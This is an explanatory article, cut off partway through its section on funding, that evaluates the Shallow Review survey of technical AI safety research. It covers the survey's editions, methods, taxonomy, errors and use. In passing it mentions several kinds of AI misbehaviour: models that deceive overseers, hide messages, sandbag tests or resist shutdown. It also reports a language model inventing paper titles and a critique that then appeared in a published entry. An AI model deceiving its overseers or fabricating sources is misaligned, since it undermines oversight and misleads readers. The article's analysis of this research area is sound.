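# The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety and Whether It Is Worth Funding

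## What is the Shallow Review, and what does it contain?

The Shallow Review is a survey of technical AI safety, the research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Gavin Leech and a changing group of coauthors have published it three times since 2023. It appears on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research community posts its work, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each edition is one very long post that divides the field into research agendas, which are lines of work with similar methods, aims or people. For each agenda, it records who works on it, why they think it could help, what they have published and who has criticised it.

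Leech began the 2023 edition by arguing that nobody can improve how a field spends its money and people without knowing how it spends them now, and that in AI safety hardly anyone knew. He said that most existing maps were too old to use, and that researchers had little common knowledge of what their colleagues were doing and why, which projects had died, and which had carried on under a new name. He relied on his own impression rather than a count, writing that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, unless one grouped them into very vague categories.

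Leech wanted the list to answer modest questions, such as what happened to the exciting idea someone heard about at a conference, or who else is working on a surprising new result and roughly how many people that is. The answers help readers find out what exists before they decide which of it is good. Although the complaint was about allocation, Leech said that directing donations was not the main aim. He contrasted the review with an earlier series by the forum writer Larks, who went through the field organisation by organisation for donors.

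### The people behind it

Leech co-founded Arb Research, a consultancy that does empirical work, conceptual work and forecasting in various sciences. He has a doctorate in AI from Bristol, though the Foresight Institute's profile *Gavin Leech* lists its topics as epidemiology, metascience and machine learning. He posts on LessWrong as technicalities. His CV also lists him as an associate of ACS Research, a group whose work appears in the review, and as a regrantor at Manifund, a platform where charitable projects raise money. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget to grant at their own discretion. Leech therefore surveys a field in which he also works and gives out money. He disclosed several of these ties in the first edition.

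| Edition | Title | Published | Authors include | Links, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* | 2023 | Gavin Leech | 200 |
| 2024 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | December 2024 | Leech, Stephen McAleese | 300 |
| 2025 | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | December 2025 | Leech, McAleese, Tomáš Gavenčiak | 800 |

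The link counts come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) and are imprecise, since the post's own methods notes put the 2025 figure at about 700 rather than 800. They are also a poor measure of the field's growth. The review explains the rise by saying "looked harder and the field has grown", and estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the increase from 300 links to 800 came from searching harder.

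The 2025 edition includes a forum post, a spreadsheet of agendas and papers (which the 2024 edition also had), and a public repository with the data and the code that processed it. Ozzie Gooen and his organisation QURI built a website for browsing the same material.

Leech's editorial commentary on the year, which opened the 2024 review, also moved out in 2025. It grew to about 6,000 words, and he published it on 7 December as a separate post, "AI in 2025: gestalt". In it he argues about whether AI capabilities sped up that year and whether the newer reasoning models are safer than the older kind, and he labels the post subjective impressions.

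The split suits the project, because the list is supposed to describe rather than rank. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) says that it does not comment on quality and warns readers that "activity is not the same as progress". The review doesn't always stick to description. For example, the 2025 list asserts that Chinese AI companies often make no attempt to be safe.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, but Leech wrote in a Manifund comment that he was fully funding a new edition by "Stephen and the crew", whom he credited with most of the work on past ones. The comment is undated, but its wording places it in 2026. He thought enough had happened that year to justify a new edition, including the return of theory and the rise of "legal alignment". The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions, so it is now about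 a year out of date.

### What is on the list

The 2025 edition sorts about 70 agendas into a tree of categories. The two largest branches are "black-box safety", which covers work on a model's behaviour, and "white-box safety", which covers work on what goes on inside it. Other branches cover theory, systems designed to be safe from the start, the use of AI to solve the safety problem, and safety among many interacting AIs. Evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do, are now so numerous that they have their own branch.

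A section on the large AI companies comes before all of these. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, with details such as each firm's legal structure, safety teams, risk management framework, critics and investors. A table compares the share of staff who work on safety, the leaders' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the average of three outside safety ratings. Some entries are blunt, such as the "None" listed for OpenAI's public alignment agenda.

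The review lists inactive projects at the end. This section matters more than its position suggests, because Leech's original complaint was partly that nobody kept track of abandoned work, but it has little detail. The 2025 edition names three organisations that are active but had no public safety output that year, followed by a "Graveyard" of two items: half of Meta's FAIR laboratory and an attempt at a science of evaluations. The section gives no reason why either one stopped.

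### One entry, field by field

The entry on "Capability removal: unlearning" shows how the Shallow Review describes an agenda. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge, abilities or habits from a model.

The theory of change, which follows a two-sentence summary, is the argument for how the research would make advanced AI safer if it succeeded. Here the argument is that a model may pick up dangerous knowledge in training, for example of virology, hacking or the safety controls around it, as well as bad habits such as memorising private data. Developers could erase these afterwards, which costs far less than retraining the model. Or they could intervene during the first phase of training so that the model never learns the material, even when their data filtering is imperfect. The Shallow Review also mentions, only as something one could imagine, unlearning a tendency towards deception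 or power-seeking. That would be much more ambitious than removing facts about viruses.

The "general approach" field labels the work cognitive and engineering. In this scheme, cognitive research tries to understand the algorithms inside a model, and engineering research adjusts a system and observes the results. The other two labels are behavioural, for studying how outputs depend on inputs, and maths/philosophy, for developing concepts that other researchers use.

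The entry then names 16 people, including Stephen Casper, Fazl Barez and Zico Kolter, and points to three related parts of the review. It lists the funders as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government AI safety institutes, and industry laboratories such as Microsoft Research, but doesn't give amounts. It estimates the workforce at 10–50 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. Because the top of that range is five times the bottom, the estimate is mainly useful for distinguishing small agendas from huge ones. By comparison, the review estimates 1–10 FTEs for research on whether models can hide messages in their outputs and "100+" for capability evaluations.

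The only item under "critiques" is the paper *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Its criticism concerns a central part of the theory of change, because if the tests cannot show whether knowledge has been removed, a developer who has run an unlearning method does not know whether the model is any safer.

The entry ends with 18 outputs: one software framework, five papers or posts under "mostly black-box", eight under "mostly white-box" and four on interventions during early training. The whole agenda is filed under black-box safety even though more of its outputs are white-box, which shows how a tree of categories can force work into a place it doesn't fully fit. Some of the sharpest doubts about the agenda are also listed under outputs and not under critiques. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, for example, studies whether unlearning can be reversed, and someone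 who read only the critiques field would miss it.

### Two borrowed fields

Two of the fields need more explanation, because the authors took them from other researchers and they carry assumptions with them.

The "target case", a concept from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, is the level of difficulty an agenda is designed for. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align advanced AI, and an agenda may be useful only at a certain level. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reaches its answers, training on human text instils roughly human values, and frightening capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive their overseers without practice, hide messages in innocent-looking text and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case lies between these two.

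The Shallow Review labels the target case for unlearning "pessimistic". It gives no reason, but a plausible one is that erasing dangerous knowledge matters most when we can't rely on a model's good intentions, and that in the worst case a model might hide what it still knew. Many 2025 entries list the target case as "average", which the review's own definitions don't include.

The "orthodox problems" come from a list of 13 that David Dalrymple (davidad) published in August 2023. The Shallow Review's web page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) describes them as "noncanonical" and as core difficulties according to one view of the field. For each agenda, the Shallow Review gives a guess at which of the 13 it would help with if it succeeded. Three are listed for unlearning: a superintelligence could hack the software supervising it, a confined system might smuggle itself out, and minds resembling ours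 are not necessarily safe. The first two are easy to connect to unlearning, since a model that knows nothing about hacking is less able to attack.

The Shallow Review's guesses are concentrated on a few problems. It matched 29 agendas to the problem that goals learned in training may carry over wrongly to new situations, 26 to the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. It matched none to the worry that any plan good enough to avert catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. That zero could mean a neglected opportunity for funders, but it could equally mean that few researchers believe in the problem or that it doesn't lend itself to papers. The 29 agendas are ones that would help if they worked, so the count doesn't show how many are working.

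Some researchers reject the list of orthodox problems altogether. In the 2024 edition, the entry on iterative alignment (routinely adjusting a model until its outputs improve) names no orthodox problems and instead says that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing". The list therefore fits worst for the agenda with the largest estimated workforce, over 1,000 FTEs.

### What the authors leave out, and whom they write for

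The 2025 Shallow Review defines AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It leaves out policy and strategy, deliberate misuse, AI rights, general tests of capability, and work close to products or regulation, such as standards, legislation and secure data centres. In the Alignment Forum copy, Arb Research adds that the review doesn't cover security and resilience at all. Leech said in 2023 that the review omitted governance and advocacy because such work gets attention by its nature. He had first wanted to cover only alignment, but he widened the scope after people pointed out that this would exclude most of what safety researchers do, including evaluations.

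The scope of the Shallow Review is not clear-cut. The review excludes misuse but has an entry for tests of whether models could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. It also excludes general capability tests but lists 34 outputs under "capability evals". The authors count restraining AI capabilities as part of safety but say they ignore most of the work on it. A topic may therefore be missing because of a rule or just because of a judgement made along the way.

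A deeper limit is that the 2024 and 2025 editions draw only on public information, mainly papers and blog posts, so they miss what researchers share in private documents and chat groups and anything companies keep to themselves. The authors say that they try to include early and hard-to-explain work but mostly fail, and end up with "legible work on legible problems", the kind someone can already write a paper about. This loss is tolerable for a newcomer but more serious for a funder looking for ideas that nobody has backed yet, because those are the least likely to have a paper.

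The Shallow Review's stated audience changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 review was meant to help new researchers find their options, show policy people whom to ask for real information, and "ideally" let funders see what already had money and how much, though it acknowledged that this last aim was proving hard. Its entries had a field for publicly announced funding. Some figures were exact, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group, but the biggest agendas had guesses such as "N/A. Millions?". The 2025 review dropped the field and states that it does not collate public funding figures. Its list of intended readers still includes new researchers, along with anyone trying to look up a half-remembered idea or find the right person to talk to, but it no longer names policy people or funders.

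## How is the review made?

The review is "shallow" in that its authors are not specialists in most of what they cover and spend little time on each agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports about an hour per entry, and Arb Research reports about two hours for the 2025 edition. The 2025 methods notes describe part of the process as "skimming papers, staring at long lists".

The 2025 edition has roughly 800 links across about 70 agendas, or around 11 each, so two hours per agenda leaves about ten minutes per link if the authors only read. The entry on red-teaming (deliberately attacking models to see how they fail) lists 57 outputs, which leaves about two minutes each. That is enough to read an abstract and decide where a paper belongs, but not to check a proof or an experiment. A commenter on the 2023 edition, who had written roughly three detailed responses to other people's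 agendas, said each took something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly.

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Leech wrote that nobody, including the authors, had read all of the material, and that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. He asked readers to correct it and added that "shouting at us is encouraged".

### From "I've heard of it" to a search

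The 2023 edition included any work that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently been doing. Because he doesn't go to parties, he guessed that he was a couple of months behind. He also hadn't looked for the "notable amount" of relevant work by ordinary laboratories and academics who don't call it alignment.

One commenter objected that choosing projects familiar to LessWrong readers would reinforce a bubble, and pointed to 16 academic projects that the US National Science Foundation was funding with $250,000 to $800,000 each. Leech replied that only one of the researchers, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing anything relevant to AGI, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* included a separate entry for the funding programme, which named Li and listed $18 million in grants.

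The 2024 Shallow Review started from the previous year's list and searched more widely. It used software to collect papers from machine learning conferences and from arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before journals publish them. It also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. The final choice of what to include was still informal: "The inclusion criterion is vibes: whether it seems relevant to us."

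| Edition | How work got in | Main branches of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leech had heard of it and someone was recently doing it | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory (plus a list of labs) |
| 2024 | The old list plus searches, then the authors' sense of relevance | The same four, plus safety by design and miscellaneous |
| 2025 | Keyword and author searches, filtering by a language model, then a manual pass | Black-box; white-box; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals (plus a section on labs) |

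### The 2025 procedure

The team began by hand, collecting links during the year and drafting a taxonomy from the 2024 list, their own knowledge and the first batch of papers. When they had around 300 links and the number was growing fast, they decided to write software to do some of the collecting and sorting.

The search covered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. Arb Research explains that academics use "steerability" as a competing term. The team also took all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, whom the post doesn't list. This should catch relevant work that uses none of the search terms, but only by people the team already knew about.

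They added all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts filed under "AI", four sets of links curated by other people, and several conference and workshop pages. The post's introduction says that they also processed "a year's worth of Twitter", but the methods notes call the Twitter search "ad hoc", so it was probably much less thorough than the arXiv search.

This produced more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The team found that the model systematically missed things, so they reclassified by hand all the links that had passed a deliberately cautious version of the filter and added many more that they had found themselves.

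The manual pass could fix a paper in the wrong category. A paper that the filter had rejected could get into the review only if someone on the team came across it another way. The post doesn't estimate how many relevant papers the filter rejected, which the team could have measured by reading a random sample of the rejects. It warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

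The team then divided the agendas among its members. A listing in the AI Alignment Forum's *Collections and Resources* credits nine authors, including Ozzie Gooen, who built the website. While writing, the team split and merged many agendas. It moved those with no public output that year to the end, and in most of these cases asked the people involved whether it had missed anything.

The team searched separately for criticism by following links back from other LessWrong posts, looking through papers that cited the work on Google Scholar, and using Ahrefs, a tool that shows which web pages link to a given page. They generally left out criticism on social networks. They say that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that their coverage of them is "likely severely lacking". Because the search was short, a newcomer can't infer from an empty critiques field that an agenda is uncontroversial.

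An author told a reader who asked about AI use that the team had written the whole post. AI models extracted details such as titles, sorted links and helped with final formatting. Arb Research says the team gave the models one simple task at a time and closely watched the results, but a reader still found invented paper titles in one published entry.

### Totals that disagree

The 2025 post gives three figures for the number of candidates: "2000+" in the raw scrape, "over 3000" in the description of the software, and 3,300 in the public repository. The final list has 700 or 800 links, which is between 21% and 40% of the number of candidates. This range is not a true acceptance rate, because the final list includes links that the team added by hand.

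The post doesn't reconcile the totals. The 3,300 figure is the most specific, since the post ties it to a particular set of data. The counts of links kept may differ because some include repeats. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* appears under three agendas, and the entry on capability evaluations lists two items twice.

### Checking by the people described

The draft ran to about 80 pages. The team asked 10 friends in AI safety to review it, edited it, and then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. The post doesn't report how many of the 50 replied or what changed as a result. Its acknowledgements name 34 people, but some of them helped with literature or advice rather than reviewing the draft.

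Specialist review matters more than the two hours spent on each entry, because a specialist can spot mistakes in minutes that a generalist would miss. But the specialists are often the people the entry is about. Steve Byrnes, who is thanked in the acknowledgements, is the only researcher listed under "some names" in the entry on brain-like AI. Such reviewers can readily catch a missing paper or a garbled summary, but they have less reason to point out that the entry omits the best criticism of their work.

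The review's 2023 entry for a group working on game theory for AI includes a critique, labelled "self-submitted", that the group's theory of change "is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". The 2024 edition also kept some reviewers' disagreements in footnotes. In one, Nora Ammann objects to the summary of research on provably safe systems, which describes the aim as getting an AI to respect people's preferences about the future. She would only specify which states of the world count as safe or unsafe.

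Readers keep checking the review after publication. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that Leech had misused "prosaic alignment". Paul Christiano coined the term to mean aligning AI built with ordinary current methods, but Leech had used it for alignment methods that were themselves ordinary. The next edition changed the name to "iterative alignment" and acknowledged the mistake in a footnote.

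### Why a tree fits badly

In 2023, Leech tried to assign each piece of work to a single cluster, as in a tree, where each item has one parent. He predicted that readers would dislike his divisions.

Commenters found problems with the review's categories. One concerned AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its developers. The 2023 tree separated understanding models from controlling them. A commenter from Redwood Research, which works on control, said that testing a set of safeguards and improving it were parts of one method. Another replied that the method still had two different uses, finding out whether a model is safe and making its deployment safer. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the same research would go in different branches depending on which one is used.

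By 2024 the "miscellaneous" branch contained so much of the most interesting work that the Shallow Review raised the possibility that its taxonomy wasn't right, "or that tree data structures aren't". The branch included many organisations that pursue several agendas at once, such as Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The 2025 edition changed the main division from understanding and control to black-box and white-box work, and allowed people and papers to appear in several places. Arb Research says the new agendas are "less charisma-based", meaning they depend less on who leads the work and more on the type of solution. The interpretability group Simplex had its own entry in 2024, but in 2025 it is one of several names under "representation structure and geometry". This makes it easier to see who is working on similar problems, but harder to look up what one group believes.

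The new tree still groups work by several different criteria. Black-box and white-box are kinds of method, "make AI solve it" is a strategy, and evals are a kind of product. A study by the UK institute that used models' internals to investigate sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) appears under both white-box safety and evals, and it fits both. In an earlier posting of the 2025 edition, Arb Research concedes that one section "isn't very conceptually clean" and calls another a "bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing".

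Commenters have suggested alternatives to the review's tree structure. In 2023, one proposed a grid. One side would list five kinds of system, from a single AI to a society of humans and AIs, and the other would list four stages, from design to long-term social evolution. Any empty cells among the 20 would point to possible gaps, which a list of existing work cannot show. But the reviewers would have to decide in advance which two dimensions matter most. The 2025 team kept the tree but said that richer structures may follow.

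A drawback of changing the tree each year is that a reader who wants to know whether a branch has grown since 2023 often has nothing to compare it with. The Shallow Review describes its 2025 taxonomy as specific to that year.

### How debate left the graveyard

One idea this affects is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The theory is that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, so a person might be able to supervise systems that know more than they do.

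In the 2023 edition, the "graveyard" of inactive and renamed ideas contains the line "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO". ERO appears to stand for externalised reasoning oversight, which means supervising a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. But other parts of the same post list active work on debate. The "Adversarial" section describes a project by Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0" and lists the paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The entry for Google DeepMind includes a debate paper with a computer-checked proof.

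The 2024 edition no longer listed debate in the graveyard. Its "Adversarial" section listed Google DeepMind researchers and a progress update on their debate work. The 2025 edition gave debate its own entry, with six outputs and the UK institute among the people and groups listed. The theory of change is almost word for word the same in all three editions.

The Shallow Review put debate in its graveyard in 2023 and in its list in 2025. Probably the work never stopped and the review changed the label. New people did join, but the review's categories are poor evidence that researchers abandoned debate and then revived it.

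The same difficulty arises with other ideas in the graveyard. In 2023 it had 17 items, some with arrows to what replaced them. One arrow led from iterated amplification (a proposal for using AI systems to train slightly stronger ones) to "recursive reward modelling", but a commenter objected that these are separate proposals for solving the same problem. In 2024 the 17 ideas were gone, and the graveyard mostly listed institutions and teams that had closed. One item was "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team. When a reader asked whether the team itself hadn't dissolved too, an author answered that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda.

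A proposal's name, team and idea can end at different times, and the graveyard doesn't consistently record which of them ended. Each edition largely replaces the previous graveyard, so a reader has to open all three editions to trace what happened to an old proposal.

### The attempt to automate the taxonomy

In 2025 the team tried using software to produce the categories. They tested automatic clustering, which groups papers by similarity, and asked an AI model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers they had collected. They rejected both results as not very good.

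Arb Research doesn't say which model the team used, what the model produced or what was wrong with the output. The experiment may have failed because the model was weak, the prompt was poor or the papers don't fall into natural groups. It is also a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about what they could do now. The team was already considering more advanced clustering methods, and expected the field to eventually grow too large for them to compile the list by hand, even with help from language models.

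### Numbers without workings

The estimates of full-time equivalents are the hardest part of the review to check, because none of the three editions explains how they were made. They could have come from counting names, asking the organisations or guessing, and the method may differ from entry to entry.

Some corrections are visible in the comments. In 2023 someone from the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents, wrote that it had about two full-time employees plus another major contributor, rather than three to six full-time employees. The entry now lists two. In 2024 the head of another small group supplied the figure that its entry now uses. Estimates for small groups are probably the most reliable, because someone in the group knows the answer and may read the post.

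Nobody can correct the large estimates in the same way. The estimate for iterative alignment was about 1,000 people in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024, and over 500 "in some sense" in 2025. The AI industry is very unlikely to have halved this workforce in a year of rapid growth. A change in definition is a better explanation, but the post doesn't mention one.

Two entries in the 2025 edition, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30–60 people. The Shallow Review may have split one entry in two and copied the details across. Readers can't tell whether there are 30–60 people in total or in each group. The names can't be a list of full-time staff, because they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who have each written an essay on the subject. Adding up the estimates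 to find the size of the field would count some people several times, and there is no way to work out how many.

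## How has it been used, and where has it been wrong?

Many readers have expressed thanks for the Shallow Review, but few have said what they did differently after reading it. Its most official recognition came in 2023, when LessWrong's editors "curated" the first edition, meaning they chose it as a post to promote to the whole site. The editor who announced this in a comment on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* called such overviews "quite valuable" and wanted one every few months, but didn't mention anybody using this one.

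The comment that comes closest to showing that the review influenced a decision is from someone at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. They wrote that the list was "great for our Summer 2024 Program planning". MATS could well use a list of agendas to pick mentors, but the commenter didn't say what changed in the plan. They also thanked Leech for his "high praise", since Leech had written in the review that MATS works well and had suggested donating to it.

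Other readers used the review for orientation, as the authors intended. One had been away from alignment for six months and found the 2023 edition useful while looking to set up a new research agenda. Another had pointed several people to it.

In one case, the review may have led people to read a neglected paper. The 2023 edition mentioned "Holtman's neglected result", which concerns corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. One reader asked for a summary of the 35-page paper. Another spent "a good hour or two" on it and concluded that it didn't solve the problem. This reader argued that one version of the design gave the AI no reason to keep its off switch working, and that a later version gave it a reason to press the switch itself. Holtman replied that the second criticism was wrong and that his simulations would have shown any such behaviour.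 Arguments about the result on Twitter may also have drawn readers to the paper.

LessWrong automatically lists the posts and comments that link to each post. By May 2024, 12 had linked to the 2023 edition, not counting duplicates and the review's own appendix. They included a news round-up, a survey of alignment researchers and a guide to work that could make AI go better. Eight linked to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, not counting two copies of the next edition, and four of them were comments in threads asking for career advice.

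This fits a stronger claim Leech made in a funding pitch, that the review is a standard introductory resource at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit. But it doesn't confirm that claim, because a link in an advice thread is much weaker evidence than a place on the organisation's own reading list. The claim rests on the word of Leech, who was asking for money.

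Karma, the total of readers' votes on a post, is also poor evidence of usefulness. The 2025 edition received 191 points, while Leech's more subjective commentary on the year received 248. People can vote for a post because they enjoyed it, agreed with it or were glad that somebody did the work. They often vote within days, before they could have acted on what they read. LessWrong runs a yearly review to find older posts that still seem valuable, which suggests that its editors don't think early votes are enough to judge a post. To show that the Shallow Review improved a decision, someone would have to name a grant or project and say what they would have chosen without the review.

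### Wrong money, wrong labels and a missing agenda

In 2023 a researcher commented that the review credited him with $68,000 from the grant programme Lightspeed, but that Lightspeed had turned him down and he had no grant. Another commenter had heard that a second funder, whose software Lightspeed used, had published the recommended grants too early. Lightspeed later told the researcher that he would get a grant because the donor Jaan Tallinn had increased its budget. The money hadn't arrived, and Lightspeed warned that the amount might change.

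The review was therefore wrong when it came out and may have become roughly right afterwards. The mistake shows that even public funding data can be unreliable, since a funder can recommend a grant and later change it or never pay it. The researcher's entry is gone from the LessWrong version, but another copy of the 2023 edition still includes it, with a figure of $86,000, so a correction to one copy doesn't necessarily reach the others.

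The 2023 edition also listed a summary as a critique of Open Agency Architecture, a plan for AI that people can formally check. The summary was a comment by the researcher Nate Soares, who had written that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The 2024 edition listed the same link as a critique, and a reader reposted the correction they had left on the 2023 edition. Anyone who counted the critiques without opening them would have overestimated how much criticism the plan had received.

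The 2024 edition also dropped the agenda of Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces human social instincts and whether AI could have something similar. This was probably an oversight, since the authors meant to move only agendas with no public output, and Byrnes had some. They restored the entry after he pointed out the omission in a comment and linked to a summary of his year's work.

### The papers that didn't exist

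The most serious known mistake was in the 2025 entry on "Neglected Approaches", an agenda at the company AE Studio. Its researchers look for promising safety ideas that others have overlooked, especially ones that would make AI more capable as well as safer. A commenter, who called the company's research "our work", reported that all three outputs in the entry had invented titles, including "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The links were correct, but the work they led to had different titles.

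The only critique listed in the entry, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't exist under that title or any other. Its link was a placeholder containing the words "example-critique". The commenter thought a language model had made up the material and that the authors had missed this when they checked the entry.

The corrected entry in the 2025 edition now lists the three real titles that the commenter supplied. The companion website's matching page, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, also lists a real paper as its first output. The critiques field in the post is now blank.

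The Shallow Review says it gave language models only narrow, supervised tasks such as extracting details. The false titles are compatible with that account, since a model can produce a plausible title without reading the page. The false critique is harder to explain, because there was no real page to extract from. A model may have filled in the whole field, or an example from a template may have ended up in the published post. Either way, the supervision failed, since anyone who opened the links would have noticed the errors. The methods notes don't explain what happened.

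The commenter didn't know how many other sections had the same problem. Software could easily check by opening all 800 or so links and comparing each page's title with the one in the list.

The review still had smaller errors in July 2026. One entry lists Sam Marks as first author of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and another lists Trenton Bricken. Its red-teaming outputs include a list of research directions that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, which is not a red-teaming result.

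### Who catches the mistakes

The authors often fix the errors that readers report, and quickly. The smaller corrections below give an idea of who reports what.

| Edition | Mistake | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wrong funder for a research project | The researcher who did the project | Corrected |
| 2023 | Doubt about whether people were still reverse-engineering models by hand | A researcher from a group doing it | Now marked "alive and well" |
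| 2023 | Misspelt surname | The person named | Corrected |
| 2024 | Missing funder for work on causal interpretability | A reader | Funder now listed |
| 2024 | Link to a critique that its author had apparently deleted | A reader | Field now reads "none found" |

Outsiders mostly catch errors that anyone can see by following a link. Mistakes about money, staff and aims usually come to light because the person affected reads the post. The number of errors readers have found is therefore a minimum, and an uncorrected entry may be one that nobody with inside knowledge has read.

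In 2024, the head of a small theory group, now called Dovetail Research, went through the group's entry field by field in a comment. He or she corrected the group's name, the target case, the list of people and the workforce estimate, and rejected the one orthodox problem that the authors had matched to the work. Only the description of the outputs was "basically right", and it was missing two posts. One entry on a young group can't give an error rate for the whole review, but it suggests that readers should trust the links more than the fields that depend on the authors' guesses.

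Correction by comment works worst for academics who don't read LessWrong, because they are unlikely to notice that an entry misdescribes them or leaves them out. Relying on comments also invites arguments about which criticisms to include. In 2024 a commenter called Satron asked the authors to remove Adam Gleave's criticism of guaranteed safe AI, which tries to prove that a system's actions are safe, because Gleave gave no detailed reasons. The authors kept the criticism and put Satron's objection in a footnote. That was a sensible compromise because readers can see both opinions, but an author still had to judge how to respond to the comment.

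### Gaps that corrections cannot fill

Some weaknesses come from the review's design and would remain even if every entry were accurate. The largest is a bias towards work that somebody has already written up. Sorting the field into agendas adds to this bias because it leaves out exploratory research and "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", as the 2024 edition acknowledges.

Coverage is also thin for academics who describe their work in other terms. One commenter in 2023 expected most of the alignment work that eventually matters to happen under other names, such as control theory, and to join the field later. When asked for examples, another reader could only point to the review's admission that it hadn't looked for such work. The prediction is hard to test, but the review could easily miss this kind of research. The 2024 review says academic work was hard to discover even after a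 wider search.

The critiques are another weak point. At least 13 entries in the 2024 edition list them as "none found". One is the entry for QACI, a proposal to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, although the 2023 edition had listed two critics of it. In the "Neglected Approaches" entry, the field is now blank, so a reader can't even tell whether anyone looked for critiques.

The workforce estimates are too wide for many of the comparisons a donor would want to make. The 2025 edition estimates that 10–100 full-time equivalents work on safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and 10–20 on tests of whether models can copy themselves. The first field could be anywhere from half the size of the second to ten times its size.

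Changes over time are just as uncertain. The estimate for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, was 10–50 FTEs in 2024, and the estimate for the corresponding 2025 entry, "sparse coding", was 50–100. Those ranges are compatible with anything from no growth to tenfold growth.

Double counting makes the FTE estimates more uncertain. Six of the 2025 entries on interpretability, from reverse engineering to causal abstractions, total between 200 and 450 FTEs, but they share several researchers, so the true number could be below 200.

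The Shallow Review's funding figures, which it later dropped, had a similar problem. The 2023 edition listed the research organisation Redwood's entire $5.3 million for the previous year under two separate agendas. It labelled both entries "whole org", but a reader who added up the column would have counted the money twice. The 2024 edition listed "some fraction" of the research group EleutherAI's $2.6 million for one agenda and the full amount for another.

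Dropping the figures in 2025 removed some misleading numbers, but it also made the review less useful to funders. Someone deciding where another $100,000 would help most needs to know roughly how much funding an agenda already has. The 2025 edition usually names the funders, so readers know whom to ask, but for sparse coding it lists only "everyone, roughly" and a few examples. It calls the same funder Open Philanthropy in some entries and Coefficient Giving in others, so a search for one name misses some of what it funds. For more on funders, the appendix refers readers to a separate review by the forum user plex.

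### Does a long list look like progress?

The 2024 edition reports that one commenter told the authors not to publish the review because its length "fools people into thinking that there's been lots of progress". The authors thought the review was worth doing, but accepted that it was "an exercise in quantity". In their reply, they also warned that activity is not progress and told readers to consider whether the work actually helps.

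That reply is correct about how to read the list, but it doesn't show that people read it that way. The entries make that hard because they give the titles of outputs and almost never the results, so a reader usually can't tell whether the work succeeded.

The review's output counts can mislead. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and six for debate, but its critiques of sparse coding include a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and gave the research a lower priority. Another critique has "bubble has popped" in its title, though it still calls the method promising. The list of outputs is long partly because papers on the subject are easy to publish. A reader who skims the counts and skips the critiques could take sparse coding for one of the field's great successes.

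Nobody seems to have tested how many readers make that mistake. The risk has probably grown, because the 2025 edition has more than twice as many links and gives the number of outputs in each entry, and its introduction no longer includes the warning about activity and progress.

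## Who has paid for it, and is it good value?

Leech and a coauthor who goes by Stag wrote the first Shallow Review, in 2023, for free. They then looked for retroactive funding, which is payment for finished work based on how useful it proved, but didn't get any. The next year Leech asked for money in advance, in a pitch on Manifund.

Leech offered donors three versions, with the money going to wages. The $8,000 version would cover 80 hours of skimming everything, at $100 an hour, and would reuse the old taxonomy and rely on commenters for corrections. The $13,000 version would involve much more effort to verify details and find consensus, and would include more commentary. The $17,000 version would add a section on academics and other people outside the usual community, and a glossy report for policy people.

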